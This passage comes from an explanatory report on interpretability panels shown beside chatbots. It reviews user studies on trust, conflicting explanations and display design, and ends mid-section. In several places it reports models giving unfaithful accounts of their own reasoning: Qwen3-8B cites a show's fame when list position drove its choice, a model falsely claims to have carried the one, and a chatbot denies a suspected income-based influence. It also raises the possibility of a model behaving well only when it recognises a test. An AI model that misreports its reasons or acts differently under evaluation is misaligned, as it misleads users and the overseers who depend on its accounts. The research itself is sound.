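CHIVE found real causes that would be just as easy to overlook. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it every time and cited the show's fame in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers, about as often as random choice would. The show's position in the list mattered far more than the written reasoning suggested.

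In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. But the name also appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped looking up xqc, so it had been copying the name from the setting.

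Testers therefore need more candidate causes than the two accounts provide, and another chatbot can suggest some. The CHIVE researchers took four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped to uncover the cause of odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In each case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The guesses still need testing, but they take very little effort to produce.

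### When no test is affordable

A traveller with one question will not collect 60 answers, although a panel could include an option to run the test. Checking the answer is usually easier than finding out what caused it. An airline's website will show whether there are direct flights, and if there are, the traveller can book one without knowing why the chatbot left it out.

Builders who can't test every conflict can test a random sample. At CHIVE's price of about $1.90 per investigation, 50 would cost around $95, plus the cost of running their own model. The results would provide the rates for the probability calculation, which could guide decisions about the untested cases. If that is too expensive, a capable model can read the transcript and estimate whether an edit would matter. In CHIVE's evaluation, a model did this as well without the interpretability tools as with them.

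Some questions have no clean test. To learn whether its model behaved well only because it recognised a safety test, a company would have to compare the model's behaviour in a situation that seems entirely real, and a convincing scenario with an opportunity for serious harm is very hard to build. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the CHIVE announcement, a co-author says interpretability is most likely to help in such cases. He considers CHIVE a fair test that lowered his opinion of the tools, but not a direct test of the strongest case for them.

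As a result, panels are least verified where people may need them most. The blog post accompanying *Would this change your answer?* recommends treating causal claims from these tools only as "suggestive evidence". It also recommends separating what a tool reveals from what the transcript already shows, so readers can tell how much the tool adds.

If no one has tested the two accounts, the cause is not established, and what to do next depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose a panel suggests that a hiring assistant penalises candidates for their inferred class, and the assistant denies it. A 52% chance that the influence is real is high enough to justify suspending the assistant's decisions until someone can test them. For a list of restaurant suggestions, the same 52% might justify only asking again.

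## What disagreement does to users' trust

A traveller who reads "I went by the available routes" next to "socioeconomic status: lower, 82%" may trust the chatbot less, but only if they notice that the accounts conflict and blame the chatbot rather than the panel or their own understanding. Even then, that blame may not lower their trust, and a loss of trust does harm only if it leaves the traveller worse off.

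No published experiment seems to have shown users a chatbot's stated reason beside a panel reading that contradicts it and then measured how much they trusted the chatbot. In the existing user studies of panels, conflicts arose only by accident, and the study designs did not include the chatbot's account of itself. The best evidence on disagreement comes from experiments with explanations that contradict themselves or the sources shown beside them.

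### Noticing the conflict

People can overlook a contradiction even within one short paragraph. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering, participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and half of the responses each participant saw were wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

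Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict the answer. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions seem to have led some people to reject the answer, but most still accepted it. In comments afterwards, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

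The difference of 14 percentage points may not be due to the contradictions alone. They occurred in responses to only three questions, and participants may have had other reasons to doubt those answers. However, Kim and colleagues cite a smaller study by Si and colleagues that also found less over-reliance when explanations were inconsistent.

A conflict between the chatbot's stated reason and the panel's reading is probably harder to notice than the conflict about Brazil, which takes a single division to find. In the Hawaii example, the traveller would first have to work out what each account predicts for a wealthier person.

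The traveller also has to look at the panel. When Theta's responses included links to sources, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People can see a panel without clicking, but they may still pay it little attention. The 2026 study by Karny and colleagues compared a panel that updated after every message with a fixed display that showed only a prediction based on the chatbot's instructions. Participants with the updating panel reported checking it more often, by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

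Participants in that study used the displays very differently. One participant with the updating panel rated the chatbot as highly empathetic, although the panel's scores were consistently negative. "I looked at it but it didn't sway my behavior", said the participant, who felt able to judge the chatbot's honesty or toxicity by reading its replies. Another participant watched which questions made the scores swing. This person had expected an empathetic chatbot, but changed their rating from +0.4 to −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, close to the panel's average of −0.46.

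The other two had the fixed display. One judged the chatbot by its replies and found it robotic and uncaring, although the display indicated some empathy. The display was out of date because the hidden scores had dropped after a change of topic. The other used the display to guide their ratings and called the chatbot mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had predicted before the chat, but the hidden scores pointed strongly towards honesty on 10 of the 13 turns. Karny and colleagues picked people with unusually large or small errors, so these cases don't show how common each response is.

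Users may also see a conflict that isn't there. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. Both used the same explanation methods to explain the predictions of the same heart disease classifier, which was separate from the chat assistant's language model. Only five participants, all with healthcare backgrounds, completed the study properly.

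Four of the five participants identified the right feature when they asked the assistant which one had contributed most to one patient's prediction. When they used the dashboard to answer the same question about a different patient, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the rankings for one patient and for all patients in adjacent panels, and two participants remarked on the ambiguity. If both tools had been on the same screen, a user could have concluded that they contradicted each other even though both were correct.

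### Blaming the chatbot, the panel or oneself

A user who notices a conflict may not know which part of the system produced it. When asked to describe the model they were asking about, four of the five participants in the healthcare study correctly described the classifier, but the fifth described the language model that ran the chat. The language model only selected which explanation tools to run and did not receive their results, which the system displayed through fixed templates. A user who blamed it for a wrong prediction would have been mistaken.

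One person out of five is only enough to show that this confusion can happen. But Barbu and colleagues also report that participants valued the dashboard for keeping the classifier visibly separate from the chat.

Users are unlikely to think of the probe behind a chatbot's panel, so they may blame the chatbot for the probe's mistakes. When TalkTuner's panel showed one man as female, he said that the chatbot "thinks that I'm a female". The chatbot had suggested dresses, which supports his interpretation, but he might have said the same thing if the probe had misread the model.

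Ten of the 19 participants in that study linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the user model shown on the panel. They had no easy way to tell the probe's errors from the chatbot's, so a panel with an inaccurate probe could damage trust in a chatbot that had represented its users correctly.

Some users blame themselves for a surprising result. In *Neural Transparency*, 80 participants wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, and about half of them saw a panel that predicted the chatbot's traits. One participant without the panel complained that the chatbot hadn't followed the instructions closely. Another, who had the panel, was surprised by how much a small edit had changed the character and concluded that they should have said more clearly what they wanted.

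Another participant with the panel faced a conflict similar to the one in the Hawaii example. They had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, but complained that the panel showed the chatbot wasn't prioritizing these traits and that it then gave them false information. The panel contradicted what they expected from their instructions, and the chatbot's behaviour seemed to confirm the panel. The participant blamed the system. This is only one comment, and hallucination was the trait the panel measured least well, so the warning may have been right by luck.

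Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, asked 20 people, 18 of them with a background in computer science, to solve problems in a simulated factory. Each person used both a dashboard and a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which drew on the same data. In interviews, participants attributed some difficulties to skill. They were new to the dashboard's layout, or thought that the chatbot worked well only for people who could phrase a request properly. They also criticised the tools themselves. For example, one participant zoomed in on a machine in the dashboard and couldn't find the way back.

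When the chatbot's answers seemed inconsistent, some participants tested it. One repeated questions to see whether the answers stayed the same, and another challenged its answers and lost confidence when they changed. Participants often felt more confident in the dashboard because they could see the values behind a conclusion. Before believing the chatbot, one participant wanted to know how it retrieved its information.

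People may place the same confidence in an interpretability panel without good reason. The factory dashboard showed the data needed to make the right decision. A panel reading such as "Socioeconomic status: lower, 82%" is the output of a second statistical model, and the user cannot inspect the activations behind it. If people treat the panel like an ordinary dashboard, they may side with it against the chatbot because it displays numbers. Figliè and colleagues did not study such a panel, so this is a guess.

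### What the panel studies found about trust

Each participant in the TalkTuner study tried a plain chatbot, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, then gave an interview. Trust rose when the panel's readings were right. One participant said a correct user model suggested the chatbot had a correct opinion of what they were looking for.

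Trust often fell when participants discovered stereotyped answers. Nearly half the participants found some kind of bias, mostly by changing a setting and comparing the results. Three received longer, more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman who got better answers this way felt that the chatbot had an extra filter that might keep information from her. Another asked it, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?"

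Users' trust in a chatbot should depend on the quality of its answers. Chen and colleagues describe participants as calibrating their trust to the accuracy of the user model, but an accurate user model can make the answers worse. If the Hawaii traveller has little money, the reading "lower" is correct, but a traveller who trusts the chatbot more for that reason is less likely to check for direct flights missing from the answer. The participants who compared answers under different settings had a better basis for their judgement, because they had seen how the chatbot treated different people.

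Participants still favored the panel when their trust in the chatbot fell. They were significantly more willing to use the version with the panel and controls than the plain chatbot, and rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 on average. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden.

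These results come from a small group, mostly students and researchers, and no separate group used only the plain chatbot. The interviews show why participants' trust changed, but not how much a panel would change the public's trust.

*Neural Transparency* had such a comparison group. After a chat of up to ten minutes, participants with the panel rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, and those without it at 5.13. If the panel had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = .042). The researchers conclude that the panel significantly increased trust.

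Their other results make that conclusion doubtful. The researchers also asked about trust before anyone saw the panel, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The group that would later see the panel started out slightly more trusting, though that difference could easily be chance (p = .193). Part of the final gap may therefore have existed before anyone saw the panel.

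The difference in final trust was also the only significant result among seven comparisons of the groups' later answers or changes in their answers. If the panel had no effect and the seven comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%

The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough figure, but a single p-value of .042 is weak evidence in such a set.

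An increase in trust, even if real, would not clearly have been a success. Participants with the panel revised their instructions about as often as the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Before the chat, both groups tended to overestimate desirable traits such as empathy and honesty and to underestimate sycophancy, at least by the panel's measure. If the panel made people more trusting without helping them correct these errors, it may have made their trust less accurate.

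The follow-up by Karny and colleagues found a different pattern. All 246 participants first chatted with a chatbot that had no panel. For a second chat with another chatbot, the researchers randomly gave 85 of them the fixed display and 80 the updating panel, while 81 again had neither. After each chat, participants rated six traits. The researchers measured how far the ratings were from the panel's scores:

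error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

The sum runs over the six traits, and both ratings and scores range from −1 to 1. Someone whose ratings were off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5.

In the second chat, participants with either display had smaller errors than those without one, by about a third of a standard deviation. The updating panel reduced errors more than the fixed display did. The benefit came mainly with a chatbot instructed to play any role the user proposed. That chatbot's traits were harder to judge than a standard assistant's. But this shows only that the displays brought people's ratings closer to the panel's own scores.

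Over the whole study, the trust of participants without a display rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale (p = .014), and their belief that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 (p = .046). Those who had seen a display showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays limited overconfidence by making people aware of how little they could predict.

That is plausible, but a significant rise in only one group does not prove that the groups differed. The two MIT studies also had different results: people with a panel ended up more trusting in the first, while trust grew only among those without one in the second. The studies used different tasks, chatbots and displays, and neither deliberately created a conflict. Builders should therefore not count on a panel to move trust in a particular direction.

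### How much a bad explanation costs a chatbot

Conflicting accounts may lower trust less than builders fear, because people seem to value having any explanation. In the Theta experiment, participants rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Wrong answers with a consistent explanation scored 5.59, only slightly more than the 5.13 for those with a self-contradictory one. Wrong answers with neither an explanation nor sources scored 2.81.

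Karny and colleagues' review of earlier research supports this. They report that explanations tend to raise trust, and that the effect depends more on how the system presents them than on whether they are correct. Even unfaithful explanations increased trust. When people could read a model's reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its output. A traveller who already wanted a cheap connecting flight might therefore ignore a conflict between the explanation and the panel that would alarm someone in a hurry.

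Self-reported trust is also an imperfect guide to what people do. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which it explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on an AI system. In the Theta experiment, adding sources to wrong answers reduced agreement with those answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, yet participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. A survey after such a session might suggest that people were unshaken, even though more of them had rejected Theta's answer.

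### When lower trust is a gain

Users often trust chatbots too much to begin with. Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted nine of those wrong answers. Their confidence in these nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 for the correct answers they accepted. People who are as sure of wrong answers as of right ones could benefit from trusting the chatbot less, provided that they come to doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones.

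The larger experiment shows which additions to a response had that effect. The last column of the table is agreement with correct answers minus agreement with wrong ones, so a higher number means users relied more selectively on correct answers.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was correct | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
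| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first two differences are negative because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers seemed plausible. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a builder would want from a panel.

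The sources are also the closest parallel in these studies to a panel that contradicts a chatbot, since they gave users separate information to compare with the response. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. But the sources were mostly accurate and contained facts about the question, while a panel contains information about the model. A traveller who learns from a panel that status may have influenced the list still doesn't know whether there is a direct flight.

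For the same reason, doubt about an explanation should not always extend to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a correct sum but falsely said it had carried the one. A user who rejected the sum because a panel contradicted that explanation would be worse off. In the Hawaii example, however, doubt about the explanation should extend to the list, because the suspected cause would make the list incomplete.

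A simple calculation shows how selective the doubt has to be. Take questions with two possible answers, and consider only the cases in which users see a conflict. Let *q* be the share of these cases in which the chatbot's answer is nevertheless right. Suppose that seeing the conflict reduces agreement with right answers by *r* percentage points and agreement with wrong answers by *w* points. The share of correct decisions then changes by

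(1 − q)·w − q·r

so users gain only if w/r is greater than q/(1 − q). If half the answers are right, the conflict helps whenever it reduces agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. If 90% are right, the reduction for wrong answers has to be more than nine times as large.

When Theta's explanations contained contradictions, users' agreement with its wrong answers was 13.6 points lower. If conflicts between an explanation and a panel lowered agreement with wrong answers by the same amount for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, a drop of just over 1.5 points in agreement with its right answers would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows whether the drop would be that small. Kim and colleagues could not measure it because none of Theta's correct answers came with a contradictory explanation.

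The calculation treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. A traveller who doubts a complete list loses a few minutes checking an airline's website, while one who trusts an incomplete list may spend hours in a connecting airport. If trusting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as doubting a right one, users of the chatbot that is right 90% of the time benefit whenever *w* exceeds *r*. When a chatbot correctly tells someone to go to hospital, doubting it is the worse mistake, so a conflict about its reasons could do serious harm.

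The benefit also depends on what users already know. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether they knew a problem's answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who knew the answer could check the AI's prediction without an explanation. Those who were unsure of their ability seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation. Similarly, a warning would help someone planning a first trip to Hawaii more than a traveller who has flown there before and will notice that the direct flights are missing, whatever the chatbot says.

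Doubt helps most when users have something outside the chat to check. When Kim and colleagues encouraged their 16 participants to question ChatGPT further, 44 of 47 final answers stayed the same. In 11 cases across the study, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these they had checked its sources. A suspicious traveller who asks the chatbot again may well get the same list, but an airline's website will show the direct flights.

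## What to show users when the accounts disagree

TalkTuner shows the chat and the panel side by side and leaves the comparison to the user. The Hawaii traveller gets no sign that the chatbot's explanation, "I went by the available routes", might conflict with the panel's reading, "socioeconomic status: lower, 82%". Builders can change this in several ways, some of which can be combined.

| Option | What the traveller sees | What the builder needs first |
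|---|---|---|
| Label both accounts | Beside the explanation: "Written by the chatbot, which often leaves out influences like this." Beside the reading: "An estimate of what the chatbot assumes about you. Accuracy for income: not yet measured." | Error rates for both accounts |
| Mark the disagreement | "The chatbot says it went by the routes, but it may have assumed that you have a low income. We haven't tested which is right. Check an airline's website for direct flights." | A way to detect conflicts |
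| Let one account prevail | "An assumption about your income shaped this list", in place of the chatbot's explanation | Evidence that the panel is the better guide to causes |
| Let the user change the attribute | Arrows beside "lower" that raise or reduce the status, followed by a new list | Steering that works |
| Show a test result | "We asked 30 times with your remark about the warehouse and 30 times without it. The list left out direct flights 24 times with it and 6 times without it." | Time and money for the test |
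| Keep the panel for specialists | Only the chat | Staff who read the panel and can act on it |

### Labels and error rates

A traveller who sees only "82%" cannot know how often such readings are right, or how often the chatbot's explanations omit a real influence. Labels could include both figures, but people may misinterpret them.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied factuality indicators, the labels, percentages or sources a chatbot displays to help people judge whether an answer is true. They showed eight users of AI tools mock-ups of a chat about a drug's side effects, some with a confidence of 85% or 30% under the reply. Some interviewees took the percentage as the chance that the reply was correct. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system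 had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

The panel's "82%" is just as easy to misread. A traveller could take it as the chance that they have a low income, or as the share of the flight list that depends on their income. The second reading would make them think the panel had shown why flights were missing. Adding "right 78% of the time" would introduce a second percentage with the same problem.

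Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a drug. Most versions included some type of indicator, and the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. People rated answers with a high-confidence indicator as more accurate than those with a low-confidence one (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). They also rated right answers higher than wrong ones, by about the same amount. The researchers found no sign that the indicators worked differently on right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence indicator probably made wrong answers more believable too.

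Users' preferences are a poor guide to how to display confidence. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, and plain labels such as "high confidence" produced the highest. The difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect on their trust, while the answer's correctness shifted it by almost two standard deviations.

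Learning the truth also lowered trust more, on average, among people shown high confidence than among those shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest conservative indicators may be preferable. One interviewee, asked to imagine a wrong answer with high confidence, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." A wealthy traveller might react the same way to "lower, 82%", even if the reading correctly describes what the model has assumed.

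The participants each saw one screenshot and had not asked the question themselves. People who use the same chatbot for months might learn how reliable its labels are. For now, the safer label states in words what the figure refers to, and omits the figure if nobody has measured it. The label on the Hawaii reading would omit it, because the reading's accuracy with real users is unknown.

### Teaching users how the model works

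Builders might hope to reduce misreadings of the panel by teaching users how the model works. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents an ambitious attempt at such teaching, a browser tool that lets people without AI training examine open models. Each cell shows the words closest to the model's activations at one layer and one token of a prompt. Users can drag a cell from one prompt onto another to copy its activations. In one example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after the user drags in a cell from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

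The researchers recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI for a session of about an hour. Some used PatchLens with a guided tutorial, and the others used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a language model is built. On a 13-question test afterwards, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions worse with PatchLens to 0.34 better, so the difference could be due to chance. The study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than 2.2 questions.

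Nobody took the test before using a tool, so the study cannot show how much either group learned, but it gives builders no reason to expect that handling a model's internals teaches people more than a diagram would. The PatchLens group answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group 67%, yet the PatchLens group rated its own understanding slightly higher. One of its weakest topics, though only two questions covered it, was the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which a reader of "82%" needs to understand.

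PatchLens did get people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. The PatchLens group also found the session less mentally demanding. That is useful in a course, but a traveller looking for a flight is unlikely to take a course.

Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens on the principle that a caveat must appear in the same place as the result it qualifies, because people won't otherwise read the two together. They did not test this separately, but it is easy to follow. For example, "We don't know whether this affected your flights" belongs next to the reading rather than on a help page.

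### Marking the disagreement

A notice that the accounts may conflict helps the traveller, because people often overlook contradictions, even within a short explanation. It also leaves open which account is right, so the builder doesn't claim more than they know.

Its main weakness is false alarms. If the chatbot nearly always denies the influence, then at the invented rates used earlier, about a third of all answers would carry a notice, and almost half of those notices would be wrong. Users may soon ignore them. The builder also needs software to decide whether two accounts conflict, and that software will make mistakes too.

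A higher threshold for the reading would reduce the number of notices but miss more real influences. Builders could instead reserve notices for answers where a hidden influence could do serious harm. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users of AI chatbots. For health and medical advice, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and trip planning. The Hawaii traveller may therefore care less about a notice than a patient would.

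A notice must also include a suggested next step. When Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students a technique for reading a model's activations, some became less confident that they understood language models, and one was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from the results. A traveller who learns only that two explanations conflict may also become less confident and be unsure what to conclude.

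Sending the traveller to an airline's website helps whichever account is right, and it also suits people's habits. In Warren and colleagues' survey, looking up more information online was among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. One of their interviewees said that a confidence indicator would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". A notice that the accounts conflict could help users make the same decision.

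### Letting one account prevail

With a precedence rule, users know in advance which account to believe. Aviation adopted such a rule after a crash in which a crew received opposite instructions from two sources.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Air traffic controllers take no part in this coordination.

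Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the final seconds in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller in Zurich, who has noticed the danger too late, tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev begins to descend, TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain follows TCAS. |
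| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The pilot in command replies, "He is guiding us down". |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. He then places the Boeing to the right of the Tupolev, although the copilot has it on the left. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. "It says 'climb'!" the copilot calls. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

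One crew followed the onboard system and the other followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that international rules on the subject were incomplete and partly contradictory.

Guidance for such a conflict already existed. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter the UN's aviation agency sent to governments two months after the crash, cites 1997 training objectives under which pilots should follow TCAS. In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to make this a requirement. ICAO did so in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account on an aviation company's blog. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014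 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a British regulation, contains the same rule.

The rule depends on TCAS being the better source at that moment. According to ICAO's letter, the two aircraft receive complementary instructions, and a controller may not know about them and may contradict them. The controller's radar also updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. If TCAS were wrong as often as the controller in these situations, the rule would make crews consistent but would not make TCAS's instructions more accurate.

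TCAS overrides the controller only when it issues an instruction to climb or descend. After its earlier alert, "traffic, traffic", pilots should use all available information to prepare for a possible instruction. Under ICAO's procedures, warnings about a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. TCAS also cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder, a device that answers its radio signals, and its estimate of direction is too imprecise to guide a turn.

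A panel would need a comparable advantage over the chatbot, and it may have one when the traveller wants to know what the model assumes about them. If builders had confirmed with real users that a probe reads gender accurately, they could reasonably trust the reading over LLaMa2Chat's claim that it cannot make assumptions about gender. Nobody has confirmed this for socioeconomic status.

No study has shown such an advantage for the question of why the list left out direct flights, and the interpretability tools that the CHIVE researchers tested did not help predict causes. If the interface showed only the panel's account whenever the two disagreed, every false flag would become the official explanation, and the traveller would not see that the chatbot had given a different one. Showing only the chatbot's account would be no better, because its denials provide so little information. An airline's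 website is a better source than either for checking whether a direct flight exists.

The traveller also has more time than the Tupolev's crew, who had about half a minute and could not investigate. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that once TCAS has issued such an instruction, the only procedure is to follow it. A panel reading is more like the "traffic, traffic" alert, a reason to look more closely before acting. If builders want a rule for which evidence about causes takes precedence, they should rank a well-run counterfactual test above both accounts.

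The rule would also have to be the same everywhere. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA*, guidance from the international pilots' federation, recommends training pilots to follow the instruction even if they believe they have seen the other aircraft. ICAO told governments to make sure operating manuals matched its procedures. If users read on a help page that they should favour the panel, but the chatbot told them the panel was unreliable, they would face the same contradiction as the Tupolev's crew.

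### Letting the user change the attribute

TalkTuner includes a control for overriding a bad reading. The traveller could press an arrow beside "socioeconomic status" to set the model's confidence in "upper" to 100%. The chatbot would then write a new list, and the panel would display an alert that the answer had changed. If direct flights appeared, the traveller could book one without deciding which account was right.

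People seem to like having such a control. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study rated their wish to use the buttons at 6.00 out of 7, and five of the 19 said they preferred the buttons to describing themselves in a long prompt. Several of the philosophy students who tried Lincroft and colleagues' technique also wanted to change the model's activations, because reading the activations could not show whether the model used what the students had found there.

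However, a single new answer can mislead the traveller. In the invented Hawaii test, the chatbot left out direct flights in 80% of its answers when the traveller mentioned the warehouse. Even if the button did nothing, 20% of new answers would include direct flights, and travellers who saw them would probably think the button had worked. If the button worked as well as steering towards "middle" did in that test, 30% of new answers would still leave out direct flights, and travellers who got those answers might conclude that status had played no part.

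Lincroft and colleagues describe a similar problem with PatchLens. A researcher can learn from a change to the activations that leaves the answer unchanged, but a novice can't tell whether the tool is broken. The panel could reduce both errors by generating five answers at each setting and showing them together. At the rates above, about one of the five original answers would include direct flights, compared with three or four of the five new ones.

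Changing the attribute may also affect more than the flights. A traveller who sets the status to "upper" to see direct flights may also get expensive hotels. A button marked "Don't use this guess" would suit this traveller better than one that commits the model to a different guess, provided the builder has checked that the button works. If the traveller only wants different flights, asking the chatbot to include direct ones may be enough.

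### Showing the result of a test

A test result replaces two uncertain explanations with a measurement. "24 of 30 with your remark, 6 of 30 without it" shows whether the remark mattered, and the traveller doesn't need to know anything about activations to understand it. Counts may be harder to misread than a bare percentage because the sentence includes what they count. Warren and colleagues did not test this format, however.

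The display should put the practical result first, such as "Here are the direct flights that the first list left out." In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning whether the answer was right affected trust far more than any indicator did. The researchers themselves told participants whether it was right, but a chatbot would need a reliable source, such as live airline data, to do the same.

Generating 60 answers for every conflict costs money and takes time. Builders could let users run the test by pressing a button, or they could test common kinds of question in advance and display the general result: "For travel questions, this chatbot often leaves out expensive options when users seem to have little money." Testing in advance would be faster for users, but it would not establish what happened in their conversation.

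The result can also seem more complete than it is. Unless there was also a steering test, the display should mention only the remark, not the traveller's status. If the two versions give similar results, it should say "We found no clear difference" rather than "Your income played no part", which would claim too much.

### Keeping the panel for auditors and developers

Some builders may show travellers only the chat. Specialists would read the panel, collect conflicts from many conversations, test a sample and correct the chatbot.

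Orgad and colleagues describe what different groups need from interpretability. Developers can use an analysis of single examples to remove an unwanted behaviour, and auditors need summaries of the whole system to enforce rules. End users need an explanation in everyday terms or a way to steer the model. A raw reading such as "lower, 82%" best suits developers and auditors. They can also see patterns that no single traveller could, such as the chatbot leaving out direct flights for thousands of people who mention low-paid jobs.

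But specialists can also misread interpretability tools. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted these tools too much and used them for purposes the methods did not support. Auditors would still need to test what they found.

Hiding the panel also means the builder can't draw on what users know about themselves. Only the traveller can say whether the label "lower" is true, and TalkTuner's participants discovered biases that its designers had not expected. A correction next month doesn't help someone booking today, and users have to rely on the company to look for problems and fix them. A builder who hides the panel by default could still let users open it on request and could publish the audit findings.

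### Readings about gender and income

A panel that displays guesses about gender or income can embarrass or offend people even when it works as intended. One woman in the TalkTuner study was "a little offended" at not being understood. A man whom the model classified as a woman said such a reading could hurt someone whose friends already teased him that way. The readings were also less accurate for women than for men, so women may see more of these mistakes.

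An accurate reading can also hurt. Another participant thought a person with a low income might be uncomfortable having to set their own status to "low". A button that clears the guess would let them remove it without entering their real status. It could reset the attribute to "unknown", the value every attribute in TalkTuner starts with.

Three of the participants who worried about privacy feared that companies might use the readings for targeted advertising. Hiding the panel would not stop the model from making these guesses, and one participant said that without the panel, people wouldn't know how much the chatbot had worked out about them. But a panel creates a new risk because it turns a pattern of numbers into a plain statement, such as "socioeconomic status: lower", that someone else can read on the screen or a company can store and sell.

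Builders can limit that risk by hiding sensitive readings until the user opens them, deleting them when the conversation ends, and banning their use in advertising. They can also word the display in terms of the task. For example, the message "This list may assume a small budget. Include more expensive flights?" lets the traveller change the list without assigning them to a social class.

Softer wording can also conceal discrimination. If a chatbot recommends lower-paid careers to users it takes for women, the notice "This list may assume certain preferences" would hide the fact that the recommendations depend on their assumed gender. Anyone who asks should therefore still be able to see the panel's full reading.

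Privacy also makes readings harder to check. A builder who wants to show an error rate beside "lower" will need volunteers who agree to disclose their income.

### A trial that would judge a design

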